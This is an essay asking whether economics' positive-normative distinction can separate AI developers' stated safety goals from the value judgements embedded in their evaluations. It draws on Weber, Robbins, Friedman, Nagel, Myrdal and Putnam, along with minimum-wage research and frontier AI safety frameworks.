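# Can the positive-normative distinction in economics separate an AI developer's safety goals from the values in its evaluations?

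## The economists' distinction and the parts of an AI safety evaluation

Economists sort statements into positive and normative. A positive statement is about what is, was or will be, and evidence can support or refute it. A normative statement is about what is good, or about what someone ought to do. "Unemployment rose last year" is positive, and "the government ought to reduce unemployment" is normative. "Positive" does not mean favorable or true here. If unemployment fell, the first statement is false but still positive. Nearly every introductory textbook teaches this distinction, and Colander and Su (2015), in *Making sense of economists' positive-normative distinction*, remark that it is about all the methodology most working economists remember.

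Companies that develop AI models face a roughly similar problem. They publish safety goals, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe low, then test their models and report the results as progress towards those goals. The goals are openly normative. The tests may also rest on views about what matters, even though they look positive because they usually produce a number. Someone had to decide which answers count as harmful, how much help to a would-be attacker is too much, and how strong the evidence must be before the company acts on it. Can the economists' distinction separate a developer's stated goals from the values in its tests? Applying the distinction to AI is an argument by analogy, with no established doctrine behind it, so each step needs checking.

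### One minimum wage, two questions

The minimum wage, which economists have long disputed, is a favourite classroom example of the distinction. The Clark Center, which polls academic economists on policy, once asked its panel about two statements on raising the US federal minimum to $9 an hour. The first was that the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job. The second was that the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits for those who do find work, to make the rise a desirable policy.

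Whether raising the minimum wage eliminates jobs is a positive question, but it can still be hard to answer. Since 2013, 30 American states have raised their minimum wage above the federal floor of $7.25, and 20 have stayed at it. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, Dube compared restaurants in the two groups. By 2023–2025, average restaurant pay had grown about 7.7% more in the states that raised the wage, while restaurant jobs per resident had barely changed (up 0.3%, give or take 3.3).

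Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, come to the opposite conclusion. They reworked two prominent earlier studies, both of which Dube co-wrote, and found that minimum wages do reduce employment, most clearly in restaurants. One of their complaints concerns a denominator. A 2019 study had measured employment as a share of the population. If a higher minimum wage also shrinks a state's population, then jobs and people fall together, and the ratio can stay flat or even rise while jobs are vanishing. (Dube's newer comparison also counts jobs per resident.)

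This dispute over a measurement choice is still a positive dispute. Once everyone agrees that the question is how many low-wage jobs a state loses, data on population and employment can show which measure is misleading, and neither side has to say what a job is worth. Many of the choices in AI tests are not value judgements either.

Even if everyone accepted the same figures, they could still disagree about whether the government should go ahead. In a hypothetical case where ninety-five of every hundred low-paid workers get a raise and five lose their jobs, someone who adds up all the gains and losses will probably say yes. Someone who puts the worst-off first may say no, since the five are likely to be the least skilled. Robert Hall, a member of the Clark Center's panel, objected to the $9 proposal for roughly that reason.

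Economists call a rule for this kind of weighing a social welfare function. It combines everyone's well-being into a single measure. Another panel member, Austan Goolsbee, answered the question about desirability by saying that it depends on your social welfare function. In *When the Scientist Is Also a Philosopher*, Mankiw (2014) acknowledges that economists who advise governments draw on a view of the good society as well as on economic science, and he gives the minimum wage as one example.

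### Hume, Mill and Keynes

Philosophers usually trace the gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. In a passage from his *Treatise* quoted in Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, Hume complains that writers on morals switch without warning from "is" and "is not" to "ought" and "ought not". He wanted a reason for the switch, because he could not see how an "ought" could follow from an "is". Hill's *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 2*, a commentary on Mankiw's textbook, connects "Hume's Law" with the textbook's teaching that positive analysis cannot yield a normative conclusion without a value judgement.

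In *Les origines de la distinction entre positif et normatif en économie*, Mongin (2018) gives a reason to doubt that the economists' distinction came directly from Hume. Philosophers began citing Hume for this thesis only in the twentieth century, well after economists had their own distinction.

Before economists distinguished positive from normative, they distinguished science from art. Mill, in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), likened the difference to that between the indicative and the imperative in grammar. Science deals in facts about what happens or does not happen, while art, by which Mill meant something close to technique, deals in rules, stated as instructions. On this view, political economy was a science. It did not by itself provide rules for making a nation rich, but anyone who wanted to judge the means of getting rich had to learn it first.

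The words "positive" and "normative" arrived as a pair in 1890, according to Mongin, with the Cambridge methodologist John Neville Keynes, father of the more famous John Maynard. Keynes divided the field three ways:

- A positive science studies what is, and looks for economic laws.
- A normative science studies what ought to be, and looks for ideals.
- An art is a system of rules for reaching a given end.

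Interest rates were one of his examples. Positive science covers why borrowers pay interest at all and what sets the rate, normative science covers what a fair rate would be, and the art covers the laws or policies by which a country could bring the actual rate closer to the fair one.

Keynes's art differs from the other two categories because it takes its end from elsewhere. "If you want interest rates to fall, do this" is a claim that anyone can check, including people who would rather see rates rise. Without the "if" clause, it becomes an instruction, and whoever gives it has accepted the end. Mongin therefore finds both positive and normative statements in Keynes's art. AI developers' safety policies consist largely of rules for reaching an end, so the same ambiguity arises there.

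Keynes thought economists could, and should, work out economic laws without passing ethical judgement, but that nobody could set sensible ideals or rules without knowing the facts. As Colander and Su stress, he kept ethical judgements out of positive economics, but not ethical subject matter. He gave the example of medieval trade, where a historian can study how the condemnation of usury affected lending without asking whether usury is wrong.

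The same separation applies to whole economic systems. An economist can explain how markets set prices under capitalism, or how a planning office allocates steel under socialism, without advocating either system. In practice, people who explain a system often favor or oppose it, and their leanings may well affect which theories they use. Still, a claim about how central planning works needs a different kind of support from a claim that we should have it. Later economists, including Lionel Robbins and Milton Friedman, adopted Keynes's distinction and used it for their own purposes.

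### What goes into a safety evaluation

Safety evaluations of AI models are mostly of two kinds. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can answer graduate-level virology questions or break into a computer network. A harm test measures what the model does when a user asks for something dangerous or when it has an opportunity to misbehave. A model might be able to explain how to culture a pathogen but refuse to do so.

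Neither sort yields a result until a scorer turns the model's response into a score. The scorer, as this report uses the term, has three components: a judge, who may be a person or another AI model; a rubric, which sets out what the judge should look for; and a cut-off between passing and failing. A multiple-choice test needs little more than an answer key, but a three-page reply about a pathogen needs a much more elaborate scorer. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance by varying the prompts or giving it tools, which they call elicitation. Without it, a low score may only reflect poor prompts or missing tools.

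Tests for biological weapons risk show how these parts are related. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Anthropic measured the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on LAB-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for biology research. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. These trials come closer to measuring what people worry about, which is how much the model helps someone who could not have managed alone.

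Developers use results like these in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tracks and what it does about them. The first dates from September 2023. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Developers derive the thresholds from threat models, which describe plausible ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

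In the policy versions that METR surveyed, OpenAI set one threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological threat. Anthropic, in a policy it has since replaced, set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Microsoft graded models as low, medium, high or critical, and used "meaningful uplift" to distinguish the upper grades. OpenAI also committed not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

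The last part is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to report which tests it ran, what it found and what it concluded. The card contains scores, verdicts about thresholds and reasons for release. Having them in one document is convenient for readers, but it also makes it easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

Keynes's three parts seem to fit an AI safety evaluation rather well. Positive science covers what the model can do, normative science covers how much risk is acceptable, and the art covers which safeguards would bring the risk down to that level.

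### Two distinctions that cross

The fit is less helpful than it looks. Call a choice inside a test or score an embedded value judgement if it rests on what matters, whether or not anyone says so. A judgement of that kind is every bit as normative as the goal on the company's website. So the line between positive and normative cannot also be the line between a developer's stated goals and the judgements embedded in its tests, since both of those fall on the normative side. They differ in whether somebody has stated them, and that is a separate distinction, which cuts across the economists' one:

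| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | "The model answered 70% of the questions." | The assumption that the questions were absent from the model's training data |
| **Normative** | "We aim to keep catastrophic risk low." | A decision to take off no marks when the model refuses to help a legitimate researcher |

The economists' distinction separates the table's top row from its bottom row, but the puzzle about AI developers concerns the two cells in the bottom row, which are both normative. The distinction might usefully catch a value judgement presented as a finding, but it would not show whether that judgement agrees with the published goals. The company whose rubric appears in the table promises to be both safe and useful to science, yet the rubric does not penalise unhelpfulness. To see this tension, a reader has to compare the promise with the rubric, and separating positive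 from normative does not help with that comparison.

"The developer aims to keep catastrophic risk low" is a positive statement, even though it is about a norm. It means that a particular company holds that norm, which could turn out to be false. The relevant evidence includes the company's published policy, its budget for safety work, and what it did the last time a test went badly. A reader can accept the statement without thinking that the aim is the right one, just as a historian can document the condemnation of usury without sharing it.

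Judgements inside the tests can also be described without being endorsed, as in "This rubric takes off no marks for refusing a legitimate researcher." An outsider could in principle write a full and purely positive account of every value that a developer's evaluation contains. An auditor could check the claim "The risk is within the level that the company calls acceptable." Shortening it to "The risk is acceptable" turns it into a value judgement, and a hurried reader of a system card can easily confuse the two.

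### Four sentences to sort

Imagine a system card for a new model. The section on biological weapons contains these four sentences:

1. The model answered 70% of the questions.
2. It gives novices significant help.
3. The risk is low.
4. It should be released.

"The model answered 70% of the questions" looks positive, because anyone with the questions, the answer key and the model's replies can check the count. "It should be released" is normative, because it doesn't follow from any number of test results without a premise about how much risk is worth taking for what benefit. "The model meets the conditions for release in the company's framework" would be positive, since it is a claim about the framework and not yet a recommendation.

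"It gives novices significant help" is harder to classify. It is worded as a factual report, and part of it surely is one, but the amount of help depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's framework uses a baseline with no generative AI at all. Once a developer names its baseline, an uplift trial can measure the difference. The trial doesn't settle whether that difference is "significant", which here has nothing to do with statistical significance.

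Economists have had trouble with the same sort of word. When the Clark Center asked whether a $9 minimum wage would make jobs "noticeably" harder to find, David Cutler commented that the word had made him pause. He thought jobs would be a bit harder to find, but questioned whether the difference would be noticeable. Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has used only two words for the size of an effect: "measurable", which means that the direction is clear, and "substantial", which means that the effect is large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved".

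That definition can be read in two ways, and so can "significant help". A difference might matter because it changes what people do, as when employers stop hiring or a novice who would have failed now succeeds. We can use evidence to assess that. Or it might matter because it is big enough that we ought to care, in which case calling it "significant" includes a value judgement.

The word "low" in "the risk is low" raises the same doubt. California brought in a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains in April 2024. One team of economists estimated that the state's fast-food employment fell by 2.7%, or about 18,000 jobs, between September 2023 and September 2024, relative to the rest of the country. The Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage* says that supporters of minimum wages present such losses as a percentage, which sounds small, while opponents present the same losses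 as a number of jobs, which sounds large.

How low a risk sounds depends on how it is stated, too. One chance in ten thousand sounds low, but if the event would kill a million people, the expected toll is a hundred deaths, which doesn't sound low. A developer could publish its scale in advance and define "low" as anything below a stated probability of a stated harm. "The risk is low" would then report a position on that scale, but someone would still have chosen where "low" ends and which harms to count. Some philosophers would add that "risk" and "harm" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, so no choice of scale could make the sentence purely positive. Others think a well-defined scale is enough.

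## The case that findings can be separated from standards

Those who think a well-defined scale is enough take what philosophers of economics call the separatist view. They think people can establish facts without relying on any opinion about what is good, even when the facts concern something as contested as low pay or biological weapons. In their view, a finding and a standard need different kinds of support, so a careful investigator can support the finding without taking a side on the standard. Separatists don't claim that scientists lack values, or that facts alone determine what anyone should do.

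### Weber and the professors

In an essay collected in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1917) criticized professors who promoted political causes in their lectures in the name of science. Their students had to attend and could not answer back. Weber asked scholars to keep the facts they establish strictly separate from their own judgments about whether those facts are satisfactory. This doctrine is usually called value-freedom.

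The name suggests more than Weber meant. He did not object to scholars stating a fact and an opinion in the same sentence, if readers could tell which was which. He also thought that values rightly decide what scholars study. Someone who cares about poverty might choose to study wages, for example, but the answers they reach had to be free of evaluation.

Weber thought science could still help a person with a goal by identifying the means, predicting the side effects and pointing out other goals that will suffer. His example was the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist who believes in direct action such as the general strike. Suppose an economist shows that a strike will fail and provoke a backlash that weakens the workers. If the syndicalist wants better conditions, that is a strong reason not to strike. If he strikes because he thinks the right attitude must be proved through action,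 he can accept the economist's finding and still strike, and Weber held that no science could refute him. Weber also denied that a compromise between two values is more scientific than either extreme, since science cannot prove any of the three positions right.

Claims about means can be tested against evidence, as can Keynes's rules for reaching an end, but Weber added that the end must be unambiguous. He noticed that people who agree on a general goal often discover, once they discuss means, that they mean quite different things by it. If the goal is to "keep catastrophic risk low", one engineer may be thinking of the chance of a disaster anywhere in the world, and another of the chance that her own company's model contributes to one. They could disagree about which safeguard works best without either being wrong about the facts. A developer who wants purely factual answers has to specify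 what counts as a catastrophe, the period covered, and the baseline for comparison.

Value-freedom is out of fashion among social scientists, but Hammersley (2017) argues that Weber's position on it is mostly sound and that Weber's critics have largely rejected claims he didn't make.

### Robbins and the ends of others

Among economists, the view owes most to Lionel Robbins and Milton Friedman. In *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Scarantino ranks an essay by Robbins and one by Friedman as the two most important works on economic methodology of the twentieth century. Robbins writes that the economist "is not concerned with ends as such" (quoted in DBx 2023, *Quotation of the Day*). For him, economics applies when pursuing some ends means sacrificing others, whether those ends are noble or base.

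Robbins (1932) also argued, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, that nobody can add up or compare different people's satisfactions without making a value judgement, a position many of his colleagues disliked. In the earlier minimum wage example, ninety-five workers get a raise and five lose their jobs. Counting these workers is positive economics. To conclude that the hundred are better off overall, an economist needs a social welfare function, which on Robbins's view no observation can supply.

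In the preface to his second edition, in 1935, Robbins similarly argued that totals such as national income rest on conventions that scientific analysis does not supply. He wanted economists to compute more of them, so long as they knew at each step whether they were recording facts or evaluating them by an arbitrary measure. An overall safety score for an AI model also rests on such conventions. If it averages a test about phishing emails with a test about nerve agents, someone has chosen the weights. A developer who followed Robbins would publish the separate results along with the weights, so that readers who prefer other weights could recalculate the score.

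Robbins did not want economists to keep quiet about ethics. He compared them to botanists, who may have views on how to lay out a garden even though botany is not aesthetics.

Taking ends as given is harder than it sounds. Witztum (2011), in *Ethics and the Science of Economics*, objects that Robbins's analysis of means and ends is less neutral than it appears, because Robbins sets the ends aside by concentrating on minimising costs. To minimise costs, an economist has to decide what counts as one. A filter that wrongly blocks one biologist in twenty may add little to the company's computing bill, but its cost is high if the biologists' lost work counts too. Someone who defends the separation can reply that the analyst should report each consequence separately and let others weigh them. That seems right to me, but the analyst still has to judge which consequences are worth listing.

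John Neville Keynes held a different version of separatism from Robbins's. Badiei notes in *The Relationship Between Normative and Positive Economics in Keynes, Friedman and Popper* that Keynes, unlike Mill and Robbins, counted the study of norms as a science in its own right. On Robbins's version, economists have little to say about where a safety threshold should be, whereas Keynes's allows people to study that question as seriously as they study the model, as long as they keep the two inquiries separate.

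### Friedman's bet on better predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, started from Keynes's definitions and described positive economics as "in principle independent of any particular ethical position". He argued that it should predict the effects of a change in circumstances, and that economists should judge it by how precise those predictions are, how much they cover and how well they match experience. A socialist and a libertarian can both check a forecast this way, using the same figures.

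He also thought that among disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, most disagreements about economic policy came from different predictions rather than different basic values. If so, better economics would do more to produce agreement than better ethics. On the minimum wage, for example, he argued that both sides want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. He thought that even the choice between socialism and private enterprise depended largely on predictions about economies of scale.

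Friedman presented this as a positive claim, open to evidence, and the evidence is mixed. Dube and his critics Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez do disagree about jobs, as Friedman would have expected, but more than seventy years of positive economics have not ended the argument. Robert Hall's worry about who would bear the losses is a different kind of disagreement. Friedman conceded that two people can agree on all the consequences of a law and still take opposite sides. Badiei adds that facts help people reach their goals but don't determine those goals. Badiei also asks what a "disinterested citizen" is, and a company deciding whether to release its own product would not qualify under any definition.

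The separatist view doesn't depend on Friedman's claim. Even if every policy dispute came down to values, a forecast would still be right or wrong regardless of who liked it. But the claim does affect how useful the separation is. If two people disagree about releasing an AI model because only one of them expects it to help novices build a weapon, a good trial could bring them to agree. It won't settle a disagreement about how much danger a company may impose on strangers.

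### Meeting a standard and approving of it

A further difficulty is that a developer's finding often mentions a standard. "The model meets our threshold" may look like a value judgement because it has a normative element. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel showed in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961) why it need not be one.

Nagel was answering critics who said that facts and values fuse whenever we describe human action. He conceded a good deal to them. Many descriptions that pass for purely factual do express a value judgement of some kind, and it is often hard to separate the two elements. But he thought the critics had confused two meanings of "value judgement":

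- A characterising judgement estimates how far a given case fits some recognised and more or less clearly defined type.
- An appraising judgement approves or disapproves of something in the light of an ideal.

His example was anaemia. An anaemic animal has too few red blood cells, and so is worse at keeping its temperature steady. To diagnose it, a vet compares the animal with a norm for its species. That is a characterising judgement, and the vet can make it without any opinion on whether anaemia is bad. "It would be better if this animal were not anaemic" is an appraising judgement. It depends on the characterising one, because nobody can sensibly regret an animal's anaemia without first judging that the animal is anaemic.

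Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if novices who use it are at least twice as likely to complete a laboratory task as novices with only a search engine. In a trial, 15 of 100 novices succeed with the search engine and 36 of 100 succeed with the model. The success rate is 2.4 times as high, so the model has crossed the threshold in that trial. A critic who thinks the threshold is dangerously lax and one who thinks it is absurdly strict can both accept this result, and both need it to state their complaint properly. The developer made a normative judgment when it chose "twice", but nobody has to make one to check that 36 is at least twice 15.

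The example works because its threshold is precise, unlike "significantly help". Nagel expected some vagueness, and pointed out that even "anaemia" has no exact definition. Vagueness alone does not undermine his distinction, since testers can settle borderline cases by convention. It becomes a problem if the tester judges the help's significance by how bad the consequences would be, because an appraising judgement then determines the characterising one. Hilary Putnam later argued that this is unavoidable for some concepts.

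### Assessing risk and managing it

American regulators turned a similar idea into a procedure. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment from risk management. To assess a chemical that might cause cancer, scientists ask whether it does, how the chance of cancer rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter. In the fourth step, they combine the answers into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainties. Management is the choice of what to do, in which officials weigh the estimate along with costs, the law and public concerns.

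The Red Book called for a clear conceptual distinction, but not for moving the assessors into a separate institution. It also acknowledged that assessors have to make choices that the science leaves open, such as whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals together with malignant ones. Counting both may raise the estimated risk. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices in advance, which at least prevents an assessor from choosing case by case to get a preferred result.

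In 1996 the Council revised its approach in *Understanding Risk*. A technically sound assessment can still fail the people who need it if it answers the wrong question. Residents near an incinerator might worry about their children's asthma while the agency has estimated only adult cancers. The new committee therefore wanted affected people to help define the problem from the beginning, with analysis and deliberation informing each other throughout. Someone who wants to separate findings from standards can accept most of this, because it largely concerns which questions scientists should answer. But the approach no longer has scientists finish their work before anyone discusses values.

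### Estimates and limits for AI

In June 2024, when only three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* something closer to the Red Book's scheme. A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm. The company estimates the risk and, if it exceeds the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. Koessler et al. thought that companies should start experimenting with such limits, but that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define them. Setting a limit requires three normative judgments: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

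Figures they cite from other industries show that the same risk estimate can meet one limit and fail another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British body responsible for the transport of dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable. A Swiss agency dealing with fixed installations and tunnels treated one in a billion as unacceptable. If engineers estimated the risk of such an accident at one in ten million a year, the activity would pass the British test and fail the Swiss one.

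Koessler and colleagues did not think AI was ready for this, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. They also saw that a limit affects the estimate. Setting the limit beforehand stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to estimate the risk as low. Their remedies included checks by regulators and outside assessors. Companies could also have different people estimate different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, making it harder for any one of them to steer the total. Anthropic now makes a comparable separation in its own risk reports, though the company both estimates the risk and judges whether it is acceptable.

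Some international bodies only assess the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and they make no specific policy recommendations. For instance, they report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, but they do not say that the developers were right to release the models. The sentence stating that "risks must be effectively managed" begins with a goal, realising AI's full potential, so it is closer to Keynes's art than to a bare instruction.

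Values did affect what the report covered. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. A reader who cares most about privacy may reasonably object to that choice, but the objection is not a reason to doubt the report's findings on cyberattacks.

The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* (2026) must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". When the United Nations (2026) announced the report in July, it highlighted the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. That is a factual claim, but almost all readers will see that it also hints at a need for stronger safeguards. Weber knew that a speaker can push a preference with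 special force this way, by "letting the facts speak for themselves", and he thought it was the worst abuse in a lecture hall. But he didn't regard it as an argument against separating facts from values, since people can fake compliance with any rule.

### What separatists have to show

Separatists can therefore allow values a large role before and after an inquiry. Nagel compared an economist who studies what keeps a free market going, because she believes in free markets, with a physiologist who studies what keeps body temperature constant. Both chose a subject that interested them, and we can't judge from that choice whether the evidence supports their conclusions. Nagel accepted that bias often affects more than the choice of subject, particularly in the social sciences, but considered this a practical problem that criticism from researchers with other values can gradually reduce.

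Separatists must show that values need not enter the answer itself. Suppose two testers get the same question, definitions and data, but one wants a model released tomorrow and the other wants all AI development to stop. If separatism is right, they should reach the same answer or be able to settle their disagreement by finding a mistake or collecting more data. If they can settle it only by deciding which harms matter more, or which error would be worse, a value has entered the answer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought scientists could avoid judging which error would be worse by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others.

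For the novice trial, this means that the developer may use its values to decide whether to test for biological weapons risks and how to respond if the model doubles the success rate, but those values must not affect the judgment of whether 36 novices succeeded.

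## The case that facts and values cannot be pulled apart

Critics of separatism worry about the word "succeeded". Before anyone can count the novices who succeeded, someone has to decide whether growing a feeble culture, or finishing the task after a hint from a technician, is a success. The critics hold that such decisions depend on what the investigator cares about, though they don't think values can change the count of 36 once success is defined. Some go further and argue that nobody can split certain descriptions into a factual part and an evaluative part, a thesis known as entanglement.

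### Myrdal's hidden valuations

In *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race relations in the United States, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal complained that social scientists who promised to report only facts kept passing judgement. They did so mostly through loaded, undefined terms that implied what was right or wrong.

Myrdal thought that even routine statistics could not be separated from values. Suppose a researcher wants to know the level of real wages in a town, meaning what people's pay will buy. She has to choose between hourly and annual pay, and a seasonal labourer may have high hourly pay but low annual pay. She has to decide which goods are necessities, and whether to include foods that dieticians recommend but few people in the town eat. Then she has to weight the goods in a cost-of-living index. Myrdal thought no index could be ideal, because the right weights depend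 on why someone wants the figure.

His comparison of Black and white Americans is a more consequential example. A researcher can compare the two groups directly, or first adjust for the fact that Black Americans had worse jobs, lived in poorer regions and had suffered discrimination in education. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the adjusted one leaves out some of the effects of discrimination, and readers may never notice if the researcher publishes only that one.

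Following the field's usual practice does not avoid valuations, since Myrdal regarded a convention as a valuation too, and a dangerous one because people rarely discuss it. He also criticised "balance". He had seen authors write something unfavourable about a region and then look for something favourable to put beside it, and he counted this habit as one of the main types of bias.

Myrdal's remedy was to state the value premises openly. He expected this to make research more objective, since readers can judge a conclusion only if they know its premises. He wanted to keep the distinction between facts and values, and he agreed with Hume that observing a situation never shows by itself that it is good.

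### Selecting, defining and biasing

Myrdal's few pages contain at least three different claims, which are easy to run together. Applied to an AI developer, they are:

- Values select the topic. The developer tests for help with biological weapons, and not for help with gambling, because it fears the weapons more.
- Values define the concept. The developer decides what counts as "help" by asking what would be bad to give away.
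- Values bias the result. A tester who hopes for a low score rechecks the surprisingly high marks and leaves the low ones alone.

Separatists can accept, as Weber and Nagel did, that researchers choose their topics according to their values. Bias is a greater threat, but it does not refute the separatists' ideal, because a tester's hopes can distort a score only if there is a correct score. Real investigators may still never get close enough to the correct score. Myrdal was less hopeful than Nagel that criticism would solve this problem, because he thought that bias affected every stage of research and that nobody could edit it out of the finished text.

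If values define the concept, the problem is more fundamental, because there is no right answer until someone has made the value judgement. This problem can occur without bias, and bias can occur without it. A clerk who miscounts votes to help a friend produces a biased result, even though "one vote" is a neutral concept. A scrupulous historian who counts a king's cruel acts may have no bias, but nobody could have formed the concept of cruelty without caring how people treat one another.

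### A distinction without a dichotomy

The most influential argument about concepts comes from *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002). Putnam accepted that ethical judgements can be distinguished from other judgements, much as chemical judgements can. Such a distinction is useful in some contexts but need not apply everywhere.

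A dichotomy, as Putnam uses the word, is a stronger claim. Its defenders classify every meaningful statement as either fact or value, and they hold that values are beyond rational argument. Putnam cited Robbins as an economist who thought people could not argue rationally about ultimate values. *The End of Value-Free Economics*, a later book by Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh, takes the same position as Putnam's earlier work. According to the review *Value-free economics?*, they reject the dichotomy but accept that there are facts and values. The review treats some economic concepts as neutral. For instance, an arrangement is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and one can check this without deciding whether the arrangement is fair.

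Putnam first asked what defenders of the dichotomy meant by a fact. For Hume, it was roughly something the senses could register. One can picture an apple but not a virtue, so Hume concluded that there was no fact about virtue. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers who met in Vienna between the world wars, began with a similar idea. They held that a statement was meaningful only if it was true or false by definition or could be tested by observation. Ethical statements met neither condition, so the positivists called them nonsense.

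Physics made it hard to maintain that every scientific term must match an observation, because nobody can see an electron. By 1938 Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, had conceded that a term need not match any observation of its own, as long as the theory as a whole helps predict what people will observe. Putnam argues that this concession ruined the case against ethics, because the positivists had excluded ethical words for failing a test that "electron" also fails.

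In 1951 another American philosopher, W. V. Quine, attacked the idea that every scientific statement is either a fact or a convention. He later described our inherited knowledge as a grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention. Walsh added that the positivists could not rule out that it was also red with values.

This history removes one argument for the dichotomy, but it doesn't show that any particular finding contains a value. It is also a weaker objection to separatists who never relied on the positivists' theory of meaning. Weber wrote before the Vienna group formed, and Nagel's example of the anaemic animal holds whether or not ethical statements are meaningful.

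### Simplicity as a value

Next, Putnam argues that science relies on values. Any set of measurements fits more than one theory, so scientists also ask which theory is simpler, more plausible or more coherent with what they already accept. Simplicity, plausibility and coherence are epistemic values, which concern how people ought to reason. Carnap spent years trying and failing to replace them with a mechanical procedure for choosing hypotheses.

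Putnam, following the philosopher Roderick Firth, argues that nobody can independently check the claim that simplicity is only a tool that experience has shown to work. To find out whether simpler theories have done better in the past, we need records of past research, and we decide which records to trust by asking which are plausible and coherent. Putnam accepts that the justification is circular and thinks it is good enough for most of us.

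Separatists can accept nearly all of this. If a model's score on a biology test jumps from 70% to 90%, testers have to decide whether the model has learned more biology or has seen the questions before. They will judge which explanation is more plausible, but a tester who wants the model released and one who wants AI development to stop can make the same judgement, and neither has to say how bad an attack would be.

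Putnam agrees that epistemic values differ from ethical ones, but he rejects the assumption that anything resting on values is merely subjective. If science can be objective while depending on judgements of simplicity, then a judgement is not beyond reason merely because it involves values. This argument counts more against Robbins than against John Neville Keynes, who thought people could study norms systematically.

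### Can anyone divide "cruel" in two?

The case centres on thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Putnam's main example is "cruel". If a parent asks about a teacher and hears that he is very cruel, the parent learns something about his conduct and also hears a criticism of him. Nobody can add "and he is a good man" without some explanation. Yet a historian can use the same word to explain events, for example by writing that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. Putnam concludes that "cruel" fits on neither side of the fact-value dichotomy.

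The British philosopher R. M. Hare resisted this kind of argument. In one of his examples, a boy in a classroom quietly hit another boy who had spat in his face. When the teacher called this rude, the boy who hit back grinned and agreed. Hare thought he had accepted the description without condemning anything. Putnam answers that the boy may have thought rudeness was bad but deserved on this occasion. It can be useful to tell someone that it is sometimes right to be rude, but nobody needs to be told that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

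Hare seems to have favoured analysing "cruel" into two parts, a description, such as "he made her suffer deeply", and a negative attitude to what he did. Putnam is unsure whether Hare fully endorsed this analysis. On this view, a person could accept the description and say that there was nothing wrong in what he did. Philosophers who still defend this reply hold that every thick concept divides in the same way. If they are right, a careful writer could replace any report of cruelty with a description of what happened and a separate evaluation, and a reader who rejected the evaluation could still accept the description.

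Putnam answers that nobody can fill in the first column. "Causing deep suffering" includes too much, because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. It also leaves out someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent, who may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. J. L. Mackie, who also treated cruelty as a natural fact, suggested "causing pain just for fun", but that doesn't cover the corrupted youth either. One could try "needless pain" or "damage to a person's life", but "needless" and "damage" are themselves evaluative.

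John McDowell, whom Putnam quotes, suggests why such repairs might keep failing. Only someone who understands why people object to cruel acts may be able to see what those acts have in common. Without that understanding, a person could memorise a list of past cases and still not know whether the next act is cruel.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than the title of Putnam's book suggests. Failing to find a neutral description of cruelty does not show that none exists, since many words with no moral content, such as "game", are also very hard to define. The evidence for entanglement is that attempts to repair a neutral description of "cruel" so often need another evaluative word. This is suggestive, but a cleverer attempt could avoid the need for one.

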